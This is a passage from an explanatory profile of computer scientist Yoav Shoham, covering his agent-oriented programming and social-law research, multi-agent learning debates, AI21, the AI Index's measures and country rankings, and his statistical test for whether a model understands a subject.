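# Yoav Shoham on AI agents, measuring AI progress and machine understanding

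## Shoham's research on agents and game theory, and how he came to AI21

Yoav Shoham, born in Haifa in 1956, is a computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence, logic and game theory. He received his doctorate from Yale in 1986, according to his Stanford faculty page, *Yoav Shoham*, and then spent about three decades at Stanford, where he is now professor emeritus. During those years he sold TradingDynamics to the software firm Ariba, and Katango and Timeful to Google. After the Timeful sale he worked at Google as a principal scientist until August 2017. Later that year he founded AI21 Labs, an Israeli language-model company, with Ori Goshen and Amnon Shashua. In 2017 he also started the AI Index, a yearly Stanford report that collects data on AI.

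A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions and carry out tasks. An agent, in the loose sense now common, is a program that acts on its own toward goals. A multi-agent system is a group of agents whose actions affect one another, whether their goals agree or clash. Shoham spent much of his academic career on agents and multi-agent systems, long before anyone built them from language models, and he gave the word "agent" a narrower meaning.

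### Programs with beliefs and commitments

Shoham says he coined the term "agent-oriented programming" in 1989 for a way of writing software as a society of communicating programs with something like mental states. He set out the idea in full four years later in *Agent-oriented programming* (Shoham 1993). He began that paper by complaining that people used "agent" in so many ways that the word had become "meaningless" unless speakers said which sense they meant. He defined an agent as an entity whose state someone views as consisting of mental components, such as beliefs, capabilities, choices and commitments.

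On this definition, a machine becomes an agent when a programmer chooses to analyse and control it in mental terms, and it needs no special component. Even a light switch qualifies. One can describe it as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want current, with flicking it as our way of telling it so. Shoham thought this description coherent but pointless, because we already have a simpler account of how switches work. He therefore set conditions for using mental vocabulary. Anyone who calls part of a machine a "belief" should have a precise theory of belief, show that the part obeys the theory, and show that the theory is useful for designing or analysing the machine.

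The basic notions of his own 1993 theory are belief, obligation (which he also calls commitment) and capability. A decision is an obligation to oneself. An agent's beliefs must be consistent with one another, and so must its obligations. It commits only to what it believes it can do, and its beliefs and commitments persist until something removes them. He deliberately left out desires and goals, though he expected later versions to add them.

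Shoham tried the idea out in a small programming language called AGENT-0. It keeps an agent's beliefs, commitments and capabilities in separate databases. The programmer supplies the capabilities, some initial beliefs and a list of commitment rules of the form "if this message arrives and the databases meet this condition, commit to this action". At regular intervals, the interpreter, which runs the agent, reads new messages, updates the beliefs and then the commitments, and carries out any commitments that have come due.

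Shoham's worked example is an airline booking agent, which he adapted from John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence". On 1 March a passenger called Smith asks which flights go from San Francisco to New York on 18 April. The agent answers from its beliefs: flight 354 at 8:30, flight 293 at 10:00, and some others. Smith requests a boarding pass for 354. His message matches the booking rule, so the interpreter checks the rule's condition, which is that the flight has a free seat and that the agent has no commitment to issue Smith a pass for another flight at that time. Flight 354 has sold out. The condition fails, and no commitment enters the database. (Nor does the agent tell Smith. He has to ask whether it has committed itself, and only then gets a no.)

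Smith then requests flight 293, and this time the condition holds. The interpreter adds a commitment to the agent itself to lower its count of free seats by one, and a commitment to Smith to issue his pass an hour before departure if he is there. The seat count drops at the next step. The commitment to Smith stays in the database for nearly seven weeks. At 9:00 on 18 April, Smith reports that he is present, and the agent adds this to its beliefs. The commitment comes due, and the interpreter issues the pass.

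In this program, a confirmed reservation is simply an entry in the commitment database, which anyone can inspect. If a new belief means that the agent can no longer do what it promised, the interpreter deletes the commitment. Keeping the design this simple required severe limits. AGENT-0 agents can commit only to actions they can execute directly, so they can't take on anything that requires planning. They store only simple facts and their negations, so checking for contradictions takes little computation. They are also, in Shoham's words, "completely gullible", because they believe whatever anyone tells them and drop any earlier belief that conflicts with it. If Smith had sent his last message from home, the agent would have believed him. Shoham wrote that the approach would eventually need a theory of authority to determine whom an agent should believe.

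### Laws for a society of programs

Shoham's 1993 version of agent-oriented programming was about designing one agent at a time. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) considered many agents sharing a space. They were motivated by a plan to fill a Stanford building with about a hundred mobile robots, each with its own programmer. No single person could write all the programs, and the population would keep changing. The robots could negotiate or call on a central controller every time two of them were about to collide, but with a hundred robots that might leave them little time for anything else. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed preventing many of these conflicts in advance with rules such as "keep to the right of the path". If every robot obeys, they avoid head-on collisions without having to communicate, but programmers can't write plans that use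 the left side.

How much a law slows robots down depends on its design, and they worked this out for robots on a square grid with *n* rows and *n* columns. If the robots are blind, one safe law makes them all move constantly along a single snaking route that passes through every square and returns to its start. The robots never collide, but one may have to travel the whole grid to reach a nearby square, which takes on the order of *n*² steps.

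A better law exists if each robot can see the squares next to it. Under this law, a coarser grid of one-way streets is laid over the fine one, robots pass through junctions in order of arrival, and they follow a fixed pattern of movement inside each block. If there are few enough robots for the size of the grid, a trip that would take *t* steps on an empty floor takes at most about *t* + 2*n*. On a 100-by-100 grid, ignoring the smaller terms, a 100-step trip would take at most about 300 steps, while the snaking route could take nearly 10,000. The robots can also still choose their own destinations and the order in which to visit them.

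The general theory defines this balance precisely. A social law is a set of constraints, each of which forbids an action under a given condition. The designer marks certain states as "focal", meaning that agents may need to get from any one of them to any other. A law is *useful* if an agent in any focal state has a lawful plan that is guaranteed to take it to any other focal state, whatever the other agents lawfully do. A ban on all movement would prevent every collision but fail this test, because agents couldn't move between focal states. Having no law can also fail it, because other robots might keep blocking an agent's path.

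Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete in the number of states an agent can be in. A computer can check a proposed law quickly, but finding one is as hard as a large family of problems for which the known general methods become impractically slow as the problems grow. Their proof converts a standard logic puzzle into a question about laws. The puzzle is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "x or y or not-z". Each clause becomes one step along a path, and each term in the clause becomes an action that works only if the law forbids the opposite action. A law that lets the agent complete the path gives a solution to the puzzle.

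The difficulty goes away in special cases. In one, few transitions lead out of each state, the number of focal states stays fixed, and the plans between focal states are short and always pass through the same states in the same order. In another, an agent's state splits into separate components, such as a robot's location and the position of its arm, and only a few laws apply to each. Designers also compute a law only once, before the robots start work, so a slow computation may be tolerable.

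All of this assumes that agents obey the laws. Shoham and Tennenholtz asked how vulnerable such a society would be to rogue agents but left the question open. Tennenholtz (1998) returned to it and conceded that the theory had neglected the stability of its laws, because some laws may be irrational for an agent to follow if different people design the agents. Keeping right seems stable, since a robot gains nothing by driving on the left while everyone else keeps right, but a law that makes a robot stand still for the convenience of others is less stable.

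### Learning among other learners

Game theory studies problems like this, where the outcome of each party's choice depends on what the others choose. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In the game below, one player picks the row and the other picks the column. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's.

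| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down gives the row player more than Up whichever column the other player picks (2 against 1, or 4 against 3). If the row player picks Down, the column player prefers Left, which gives 1, to Right, which gives 0. So Down and Left is the only equilibrium, with payoffs of 2 for the row player and 1 for the column player. Now suppose the same two people play many rounds. If the row player keeps playing Up, an attentive column player will notice and switch to Right, and their payoffs rise to 3 and 2. Both are better off, even though playing Up looks like a mistake in any single round.

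The game comes from *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2006), which the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published in 2007 together with replies. They concluded that learning cannot be separated from teaching when there are several learners, since the row player teaches the column player by being stubborn. Methods that work for a single learner in a passive environment are therefore not guaranteed to work in this setting.

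Their larger complaint was that researchers kept proposing learning methods without saying what the methods were for. They found five separate agendas in the literature, each with its own standard of success:

- Computational: use learning as a way to calculate some property of a game. In "fictitious play", from 1951, each player counts the other's past moves and plays the best reply to those frequencies. In games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the frequencies settle into an equilibrium.
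- Descriptive: find out how people, animals or organisations in fact learn in one another's company. A model succeeds if it matches their behaviour, for instance in laboratory experiments.
- Normative: work out which learning rules are in equilibrium with each other, so that no player would want to swap his rule for another. Shoham and his co-authors knew of only one example.
- Prescriptive and cooperative: design agents that share a goal but act separately, such as the local controllers of a large system. The joint result counts, along with what it costs in computation and communication.
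- Prescriptive and non-cooperative: design one agent that earns a high reward in an environment full of other agents, some of which may be learning too.

Most of the results they surveyed proved that a method, playing against copies of itself, converges to an equilibrium of the single-round game. Shoham and colleagues thought this was a poor test, and not only because it would reward the players in the game above for settling on the worse outcome. A strategy for a repeated game has to specify what to do after every possible history, and no real player considers them all, so equilibrium is of little use for predicting play or advising players. They illustrated this, partly in fun, with the 2005 rock-paper-scissors championship in Toronto. The equilibrium strategy is to choose at random with equal odds, but the winner among 495 entrants was a lawyer who said he read his opponents' minds. Convergence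 proofs also describe how agents end up playing but often leave out how much they earn.

They still expected two players who repeat a simple game for long enough to drift toward equilibrium, and they noted that approximate equilibria had helped people write good poker programs. Powers and Shoham had already proposed a different standard for the non-cooperative agenda. A learning method should do nearly as well as possible against a chosen class of opponents, never fall much below the payoff it could guarantee against any opponent, and perform well against copies of itself.

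Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin wrote one of the replies, *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question* (Stone, 2007). He agreed that the field needed clearer questions but objected that the article forced a broad subject into the language of game theory. His example was robot soccer, where each player has ten teammates and eleven opponents, decides ten times a second on incomplete information, and faces continuous choices about where to run and kick. One could model all this as a game, but that would not help anyone build a winning team. He added that an agent can learn without assuming that others do, whereas teaching requires another agent that learns. The two sides hardly differ on equilibrium in complicated settings. Stone's objection carries weight against the list of agendas, all of which he read as game-theoretic except perhaps the last, and Shoham and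 colleagues had themselves said that the list might need more entries.

Shoham's fullest treatment of the field is *Multiagent Systems: Algorithmic, Game-Theoretic, and Logical Foundations*, a 2009 textbook he wrote with Kevin Leyton-Brown, his former doctoral student. The two have since written together on machine understanding.

### AI21 and the word "agent"

AI21 started separately from this research. Shoham described its founding in an April 2026 CTech interview, *Both the utopia and apocalypse scenarios ignore AI's limitations*. After returning to Israel, he had set up WeCode, a project that trains programmers from underrepresented groups, and a participant suggested that he meet her boyfriend, Ori Goshen. When the two decided to start a company, they invited Shashua, whom Shoham knew from Stanford. Shoham said their technological thesis centred on "deep statistical learning". That is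 the tradition of language models, which learn from data, and it is very different from having a programmer write commitment rules by hand.

Shoham returned to agents in July 2025 with an opinion piece in the Israeli newspaper Calcalist, *OpenAI lit the spark, but real agents require more than hype*, published days after OpenAI launched an "Agent Mode". He wrote that companies now called almost any tool that strings commands together an agent. He called this "agentwashing" and warned that the term "agent" would lose its meaning before the technology matured. He wanted people to distinguish simple scripts from systems with real autonomy, and to ask how independent a product is and what oversight it has. He had opened his 1993 article with a similar complaint, though at that time he thought the term had already lost its meaning.

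Two months later, however, the programmer Willison (2025) reported in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* that he had begun using the word in conversation without feeling any need to define it. Both views could be right, since engineers may agree on a usage among themselves while marketing departments keep using the word as they did before.

Today's agents fit the 1993 definition awkwardly. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) describes the usual design, in which developers place a language model inside a larger system that can then combine tasks and make plans for situations nobody specified beforehand. AGENT-0 could not do this, but it had a database of commitments that a person could read and an interpreter that acted on each one when its time came. If a language model writes that it will issue Smith's boarding pass on 18 April,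 the promise has no effect unless the software around the model records it and acts on it. One can still describe such a system as having beliefs and commitments, as one can a light switch. But Shoham's stricter conditions include an identifiable component that demonstrably obeys a theory of belief, and it is hard to see how a language model on its own would meet that one.

Other researchers from the older agent tradition see the same gap. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, argue that the new systems need explicit models of cognition, cooperation and governance, which the older field already has. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, asks whether the industry is reinventing the wheel. Michael Littman, whose learning algorithms appear in the 2007 survey, shared the complaint about forgotten work in Robohub's *AIhub coffee corner*, a discussion among researchers,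 but he was more relaxed about it. He compared language models to a new programming language in which people can write the programs they used to struggle with.

Shoham draws few connections between his early papers and his company. In the CTech interview and the Calcalist article, he does not trace AI21's agent system, Maestro, to agent-oriented programming, social laws or the work on learning. He told CTech that AI21 had moved from the language model toward orchestration, the management of several AI agents working in parallel, because language models alone are not reliable enough. He also expects the field to combine statistical methods with symbolic ones, the tradition in which he wrote AGENT-0.

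In the article, Shoham imagines that his agent asks yours for travel quotes, and that yours works for an agency that favours one airline. A common protocol would let the two exchange messages, as AGENT-0's agents did, but Shoham would probably not get the best deal. He wrote that such agents need contracts and incentive structures before anyone can expect them to cooperate. Tennenholtz had raised much the same problem in 1998, when he asked why an agent should obey a law that somebody else designed.

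## How the AI Index measures AI, and Shoham's part in it

Shoham started the AI Index in the same year as AI21. When the first report came out at the end of November 2017, he said that people were "flying blind" in their discussions of AI because they lacked the data to judge it, according to Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*. Shoham (2017) expanded on this argument in *Towards the AI Index*, published in *AI Magazine*. People disagreed about whether AI would raise productivity and lengthen lives, or destroy jobs and concentrate wealth. He thought this natural in a field "with more unknowns than knowns", which was why he wanted the debate to rest on facts. Even AI researchers struggled to keep track of their own field, but he held them responsible for explaining it to outsiders and proposed doing so through an open, not-for-profit index.

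The index grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on AI, a Stanford project that Eric and Mary Horvitz endowed to review the field periodically. The study's faculty director, Russ Altman, said it needed more continuous figures to supplement those reviews. Shoham conceived the index and assembled its first steering committee: Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International, the MIT economist Erik Brynjolfsson, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI.

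Shoham chaired the committee for the first three reports. *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* by Shoham, Perrault and colleagues (2018) and *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report* by Perrault, Shoham and colleagues (2019) both list him as chair. The next report, *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), came out in March 2021 from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which now publishes the index. It lists Clark and Perrault as co-directors and Shoham as founding director, so he gave up the chair at some point in the fifteen months between the 2019 and 2021 reports. Stanford HAI's *People of AI Index* dates Clark's time as co-chair from 2019, which would put the change right at the start of that period. Shoham is still a member of the committee.

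### What the first report counted

Shoham and his colleagues sorted most of their 2017 data into two groups, which Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) describes as the "how much" and the "how good" of the field. The first, "Volume of activity", covered measures such as conference attendance, course enrolment, published papers and investment in startups. The second, "Technical performance", covered how well computers could do tasks such as recognising what is in an image or proving a theorem. The rest of the report looked at how the trends related to one another, compared machines with people on a short list of tasks, included comments from AI experts, and discussed what was missing.

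According to the activity figures reported by Stanford News, the number of AI papers published each year had grown ninefold in two decades. Since 2000, the number of active AI startups had grown fourteenfold and venture capital investment sixfold.

The paper count shows how much such figures depend on definitions. A year later, with another year of growth to include, Shoham and colleagues put the rise since 1996 at eightfold. For that chart they counted papers in the Scopus database that matched the search term "Artificial Intelligence", while other charts in the same report used a different keyword method from the publisher Elsevier. They also found that computer science papers had grown sixfold, so AI papers had grown by only about a third relative to the larger field.

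The investment figure had gaps too. Shoham said that the first report was still very US-centric, and that he would like to add government and corporate spending to the venture capital figure. The 2018 report was somewhat less US-centric. In its data, 83% of the AI papers from 2017 came from outside the United States, which suggests how much a mainly American view had left out.

To measure performance, the committee used existing benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) for image processing, language understanding and games such as chess and Go. Machines were approaching or passing human scores in image and speech recognition. In MIT Technology Review's *Progress in AI isn't as Impressive as You Might Think* (2017), Brynjolfsson warned against reading too much into these scores. A system trained to classify images could do little else, and could fail if the task changed slightly.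 Shoham agreed, telling Stanford News that computers still lacked the common sense of a five-year-old.

### One number for a whole field

The committee also tried to reduce AI activity to a single figure, the AI Vibrancy Index, which it labelled exploratory. It took three yearly series: AI papers in Scopus, enrolment in introductory AI and machine-learning courses at Stanford, and venture capital investment in AI startups. Nobody can add papers, students and dollars together, so the committee divided each series by its own value in 2000. Each one then starts at 1, and a value of 5 means fivefold growth. The index for a given year is the plain average of the three:

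Index = (papers ÷ papers in 2000 + enrolment ÷ enrolment in 2000 + investment ÷ investment in 2000) ÷ 3

Suppose papers have doubled since 2000, enrolment has grown fivefold and investment eightfold. The index is then (2 + 5 + 8) ÷ 3, or 5. If investment then falls to twice its 2000 level, the index drops to 3, even though no AI system has become worse. A breakthrough would not raise the index until it led to more papers, enrolment or investment.

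The averaging also gives the most weight to the series that has grown most, so in this example investment supplies more than half of the total before the crash. A different base year would change all three multiples. One of the three series covers only course enrolment at one Californian university.

Critics soon pointed out that activity is different from progress. An opinion piece in the trade publication SupplyChainBrain contrasted the 2017 report's counts (18,664 papers in 2016, and 743 venture-backed companies by July 2017) with the view that current methods relied on brute force and were not intelligent. MIT Technology Review quoted a comment by Michael Wooldridge, who led computer science at Oxford, that there was clearly an AI bubble. If he was right, the growth in papers, enrolments and investment might partly have been due to excitement about AI.

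This objection applies to the AI Vibrancy Index, since all three of its series measure activity. The committee claimed only that the index measured the "liveliness" of the field, which is fair, but a single rising line is easy to read as progress. The objection has little force against the 2017 report as a whole, which separated activity from performance. At least two of the people who wrote it also said publicly how far machines still had to go.

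### Turning indicators into country ranks

In 2019, while Shoham was still chair, the committee introduced the similarly named Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which compares countries. The first version used 34 indicators. Perrault and colleagues called single rankings of countries "notoriously tricky" and let users choose their own settings. But five years later, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024), which had Shoham among its seven authors, ranked 36 countries using 42 indicators grouped into eight "pillars".

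They began by putting every indicator on a scale from 0 to 100, where the lowest country gets 0 and the highest gets 100:

Score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

In 2023, private investment in AI was $67.22 billion in the United States and $7.76 billion in China. If the lowest country received almost nothing, China scores about 12 on this indicator despite ranking second. One country with a very high figure can therefore push all the others toward the bottom of the scale, where small differences decide their order.

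The next step is a weighted average of the indicators within each pillar, and the last is a weighted average of the pillars. Users can set each weight from 0 to 10 with a slider. The default weights are the medians of those proposed by four senior members of the AI Index team. Research and development got 10, the economy 8, infrastructure 6, and policy and governance 4. Responsible AI, education and public opinion got 2 each, and diversity 1.

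The weights reflect both how important the four thought each subject was and how good they thought its data were. They considered education and responsible AI relatively important, but gave them low weights because the data covered some countries much better than others. The education pillar, for instance, counts only study programmes taught in English. A reader can't tell from a weight of 2 alone whether the team thought the subject minor or the data poor.

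A ranking can easily reverse. For example, if countries A and B have identical scores on six pillars, their order depends only on the other two.

| | Research and development | Policy and governance | Average with weights 10 and 4 | Average with weights 10 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 30 | 20 | 27.1 | 26.3 |
| Country B | 20 | 40 | 25.7 | 27.5 |

With the default weights, country A ranks above country B. If a user moves the policy slider from 4 to 6, B ranks above A, even though nothing has changed in either country.

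Fattorini and colleagues give the same warning about their own results, cautioning that slight adjustments can move countries in the middle of the table a long way. In 2023, only about 9 points separated the United Kingdom in third place from Singapore in tenth. The United States scored 70.06 and China 40.17, a gap that modest changes in the weights are unlikely to close. In the ranking adjusted for population, Luxembourg comes first, Singapore second and the United States third.

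The ranking also has the same problem as the older index, because none of its 42 indicators measures how well a country's AI systems perform. The tool counts notable models, papers, patents, investment, supercomputers and social media posts about AI. It also counts AI-related laws, and a law restricting AI adds as much to a country's score as one promoting it.

Comparisons between years also need care. Republic World (2025) reported that India had jumped from seventh place to third in the 2025 edition, which uses data from 2024, but the 2024 paper had ranked India fourth for 2023. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (2025) notes that Stanford revised the tool between the two editions, and Stanford may have recalculated the earlier ranks. Although its rank rose, India's published score fell from 25.54 to 21.59.

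### Shoham on Israel's rank and its budget

Shoham has told people not to take such rankings too seriously. He did so in March 2025, in an interview with the Israeli business newspaper Globes, *Yoav Shoham: AI isn't too smart, it's too dumb*. The interviewers noted that he advised Israel's national AI programme. They then put to him the State Comptroller's finding that the country had no AI strategy, no supercomputer and a very small budget, and added that it had slipped in international rankings. "You have to take these rankings with a grain of salt," he replied. He said he knew this well because he had built the leading one, the Global AI Vibrancy rankings. (That is a generous way to describe a team effort, though the tool does date from his time as chair.)

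The advice is sound. Israel was outside the top ten for 2023 in absolute terms, but among the stronger countries once Fattorini and colleagues adjusted for population. The advice was also a convenient answer for an adviser to the programme, and it did not address the Comptroller's complaints about strategy, computing power and money.

Shoham more or less agreed with the Comptroller about funding. The government had approved one billion shekels for the programme, a sum he called tiny. Asked how much it needed, he said "ten times more", but added that it was not his place to set national priorities. He gave no breakdown of that figure. He said that Israeli universities had fewer than 100 researchers in core AI, about as many as Stanford alone, and that the number should at least double. He thought Israel could never match the United States or the Gulf states in processors, and should rely on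 its skill with algorithms while securing access to computing power abroad. He cited France as having put AI high on its agenda, and said that professionals should lead such efforts, free of bureaucracy and politics.

Shoham was also running an Israeli AI company at the time, which might well benefit from a programme ten times the size. That is a reason to want the calculation behind the estimate, though it doesn't make the estimate wrong.

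### Benchmarks that stop separating models

The ninth report, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, came out in April 2026 with Perrault and Yolanda Gil as co-chairs. It fills many of the gaps in the first report, with chapters on responsible AI, policy and public opinion, and for the first time separate chapters on science and medicine. It estimates AI systems' energy use, water use and emissions, and counts documented AI incidents, which rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. It also reports that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years. One of the gaps Shoham originally identified has been harder to fill. The report puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, but says the Chinese figure probably understates total spending because it leaves out state guidance funds.

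AI performance had improved greatly since 2017. On SWE-bench Verified, in which models repair faults in real software projects, the best scores rose from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline in a year. On OSWorld, which tests whether agents can carry out tasks on an ordinary computer, the success rate rose from 12% to about 66%. But the unevenness that Brynjolfsson described in 2017 remained. A Google model won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model at reading analogue clocks got the time right only 50.1% of the time.

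Rapid progress makes AI harder to measure. Once the leading models get nearly every question on a benchmark right, researchers can no longer use it to tell which model is better or whether the models are still improving. They call this saturation. If a model's true success rate on a 500-question test is 97%, chance alone will usually put its score anywhere between about 95.5% and 98.5%, so a rival that scores one point higher may be no better. Mistakes in the answer key can make the comparison even less reliable.

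As early as 2021, the AI Index report described how researchers had built a language test, SuperGLUE, because models had outgrown its predecessor, GLUE, and how models then quickly reached human level on SuperGLUE too. For two problems in symbolic reasoning, it instead used a benchmark that could change over time and gave each system credit for its share of what a whole group of systems could solve.

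In 2026 the co-chairs wrote that benchmarks in general were saturating and that leading models had become "nearly indistinguishable from one another". In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7%. A gap this narrow could mean that the models are about equally good or that the test has too few hard questions left to tell them apart, and it is impossible to know which from the scores alone. The co-chairs also warned that leading developers were disclosing less and that independent tests did not always confirm what developers reported. A high average can also hide rare but absurd mistakes, and Shoham has tried to address this weakness with a test of his own.

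Harder questions would only partly help, because a test can also measure the wrong thing. The 2026 report cites a review of more than 500 studies of clinical AI, in which nearly half relied on exam-style questions and only 5% used real clinical data.

### Company people on the committee

The index depends on people who know the field well, and many of them work for companies it measures. Clark was at OpenAI when he joined the first committee, and Shoham co-founded AI21 the same year. Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Toutiao helped fund the first report. In the 2026 report, five of the eighteen committee members are affiliated with companies: Clark with Anthropic, James Manyika with Google, Juan Carlos Niebles with Salesforce, Shoham with AI21, and Terah Lyons with the bank JPMorgan Chase. Shoham also contributed to the chapter on technical performance, which compares the models of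 AI21's competitors.

Shoham answered in VentureBeat's *AI Index 2019 assesses global AI research investment and impact* (2019) that the team had set out to be "religious about the quality and objectivity of the data". The introduction to the 2026 report acknowledges that much of the data about AI comes from organisations with a stake in its success, and presents the index as an independent alternative.

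Some evidence supports this. The 2026 AI Index criticises developers for withholding information and for patchy reporting on safety tests, which a committee working for those developers would be unlikely to emphasise. The Index also publishes its data, so outsiders can check the charts. It is much harder for them to check what the committee decided not to measure, or how it chose between two defensible definitions, and a member's interests could affect those decisions without anyone noticing.

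In January 2026, Stanford HAI (2026) announced six new committee members, five from universities and Elham Tabassi from the Brookings Institution. By November, Clark had become an emeritus member, and Silvio Savarese, the chief scientist of Salesforce's research arm, was co-chair with Gil. The committee's web page now identifies Shoham only by his Stanford title and doesn't mention AI21.

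## Shoham's test of whether a model understands a subject

Shoham thinks that rare but absurd mistakes should count against any claim that a model understands a subject, however high its average score. He gave an early account of this view at a May 2023 seminar. Stanford University's announcement said that he agreed with Alan Turing that machines could understand, but considered the language models of the day necessary but not sufficient. *Understanding Understanding* (Leyton-Brown and Shoham, 2024) offers a mathematical definition of understanding and a test that applies equally to people and machines. Leyton-Brown and Shoham both listed AI21 among their affiliations.

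### Judging by answers alone

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who produces sensible replies in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters, without understanding a word. Many sceptics view language models similarly, saying that they only calculate statistics, or handle syntax without meaning, or have no model of the world. Others, such as Blaise Agüera y Arcas, reply that statistics can amount to understanding.

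Leyton-Brown and Shoham agreed with some of the sceptics' conclusions but found their arguments weak. They asked whether linking a model's words to a database of facts would be enough to give it "semantics", and why it would need a model of the world. They thought the debate had gone nowhere because nobody had defined understanding clearly.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham take their own definition from pragmatism, the philosophical tradition in which a concept means no more than its practical effects. If two agents answer every question about a subject equally well, a pragmatist sees no further fact about which of them "really" understands it. So Leyton-Brown and Shoham judge understanding only by the answers. In 1993, by contrast, Shoham wanted anyone who spoke of a machine's beliefs to point to the part of the machine that held them.

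Leyton-Brown and Shoham contrasted their view with that of Christopher Potts and colleagues, who in 2021 distinguished pragmatism from internalism and referentialism. An internalist inspects how a system works, and a referentialist asks whether the things inside it correspond to concepts defined outside it. According to Leyton-Brown and Shoham, Potts and colleagues preferred these two approaches because behavioural tests are fallible and developers can manipulate them or tune a model to them. Leyton-Brown and Shoham accepted this criticism of existing tests but thought the two other approaches were too ill-defined to apply rigorously.

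The case for looking inside is stronger than that reply suggests. Imagine two calculators, one that multiplies by the usual method and one that looks up answers in a table of products of numbers below 1,000. They give identical answers until somebody enters 1,001. Leyton-Brown and Shoham could consistently say that larger numbers belong to a different subject, but users seldom know in advance what they will need to ask. Knowing how each calculator works would help predict its answers to new questions, which gives even a pragmatist some reason to look inside.

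### A scope and two thresholds

Leyton-Brown and Shoham point out that people always understand something in particular, such as arithmetic, magnetism or Buddhism. Their definition therefore begins with a *scope*, a set of questions with a probability attached to each. The probabilities let an examiner give more weight to questions that are common, important or difficult. Arithmetic for a fifteen-year-old and arithmetic for a professional mathematician are different scopes. A scope also includes natural rephrasings of its questions, so that nobody can pass by memorizing one wording.

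A scoring function then gives each possible answer to each question a score between 0 and 1. An answer that scores 0 is called *ridiculous*. "I don't know" is always among the possible answers, and its score depends on the question. It may score 0 as an answer to 1 + 1. Leyton-Brown and Shoham would have given it a high score as an answer to whether P equals NP, a problem about the limits of computation that was unsolved when they wrote.

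An agent understands the scope if it meets both of these conditions:

- Its average score, taking the probabilities into account, is at least the passing grade, PG. They suggest 0.7 as an example.
- The probability that it gives a ridiculous answer to a question from the scope is at most RID, a limit so low as to be negligible. Their example is 0.001, or one question in a thousand.

Suppose the examiner gives 1 for a right answer and 0.3 for "I don't know". A cautious model answers 60% of the questions correctly and says "I don't know" to the rest. It averages 0.72 and never gives a ridiculous answer, so it passes. A more knowledgeable model fails if it averages 0.9 but gives a ridiculous answer to one question in a hundred.

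They had three reasons for not setting RID at zero. No finite test could distinguish an agent that never gives ridiculous answers from one that gives them extremely rarely. We also regularly say that people understand things despite the occasional strange lapse. And the language models of the time that gave ridiculous answers gave them often enough to fail the looser condition anyway.

### How many questions it takes

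Nobody can ask every question in a large scope, so the tester draws questions at random and independently, according to their probabilities. The results give a range of plausible values for the agent's true average score and another for its true rate of ridiculous answers. There are three possible verdicts:

- *Understands*, if even the lowest plausible average reaches PG and even the highest plausible rate of ridiculous answers stays within RID.
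- *Does not understand*, if even the highest plausible average falls short of PG, or even the lowest plausible rate exceeds RID.
- *Undecided*, in every other case. The tester then needs more questions or has to accept a greater risk of error.

To find these ranges, Leyton-Brown and Shoham use a Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far a sample is likely to stray from the truth. If the observed average or rate is *x*, a true value *y* remains plausible as long as

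d(x, y) ≤ ln(1/δ) ÷ n

where *n* is the number of questions, δ is the risk of error the tester accepts, and

d(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)).

For a verdict of "does not understand", the tester uses δ/2 in place of δ, because either condition alone can produce that verdict and so there are two ways to get it wrong. With δ at 0.05, any verdict the tester reaches is correct with a probability of at least 95%, however large the scope. (This holds for a test whose length the tester fixes beforehand. Someone who checks after every question and stops at the first welcome result will be wrong more often.)

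The formula becomes much simpler when the agent has given no ridiculous answers at all. If its true rate is *r*, it gets through *n* questions without one with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest plausible rate is the one that would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

highest plausible r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 1,000 answers with no ridiculous ones, this limit is about 0.003, which is three times too high for a RID of 0.001. The tester needs 2,995 such answers to lower it to 0.001, or about 5,700 answers in total if one is ridiculous. The table shows the same limit for several other results.

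| Questions asked | Ridiculous answers | Plausible true rate | Verdict with RID at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | at least 0.009% | Undecided |
| 1,000 | 0 | at most 0.30% | Undecided |
| 1,000 | 10 | at least 0.37% | Does not understand |
| 10,000 | 0 | at most 0.03% | Meets the condition |
| 10,000 | 3 | at most 0.09% | Meets the condition |

Checking the average score takes fewer questions. If an agent averages 0.9 over 100 questions, its true average is plausibly at least 0.81. That is enough to show that it meets a passing grade of 0.7, but not one of 0.85. If it has the same average over 1,000 questions, the lower limit rises to 0.875, which is enough for 0.85 too.

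Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded that 1,000 questions are often enough to assess the average and that 10,000 are often appropriate for assessing ridiculous answers. These numbers are so low only because the Chernoff bound works well for rates close to zero. With the simpler Hoeffding bound, they would have needed more than ten million answers, none of them ridiculous, to bring the plausible rate of ridiculous answers down to about 0.0005.

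Even a test of 10,000 questions is expensive. Software can put the questions to a model, but in most subjects a person has to judge the answers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham estimated that human assessment costs $5 to $50 per answer, so at $10 each a full test would cost $100,000. Developers would have to pay this again whenever they retrained the model or the set of questions changed, an expense the two considered prohibitive.

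### Letting one procedure answer many questions

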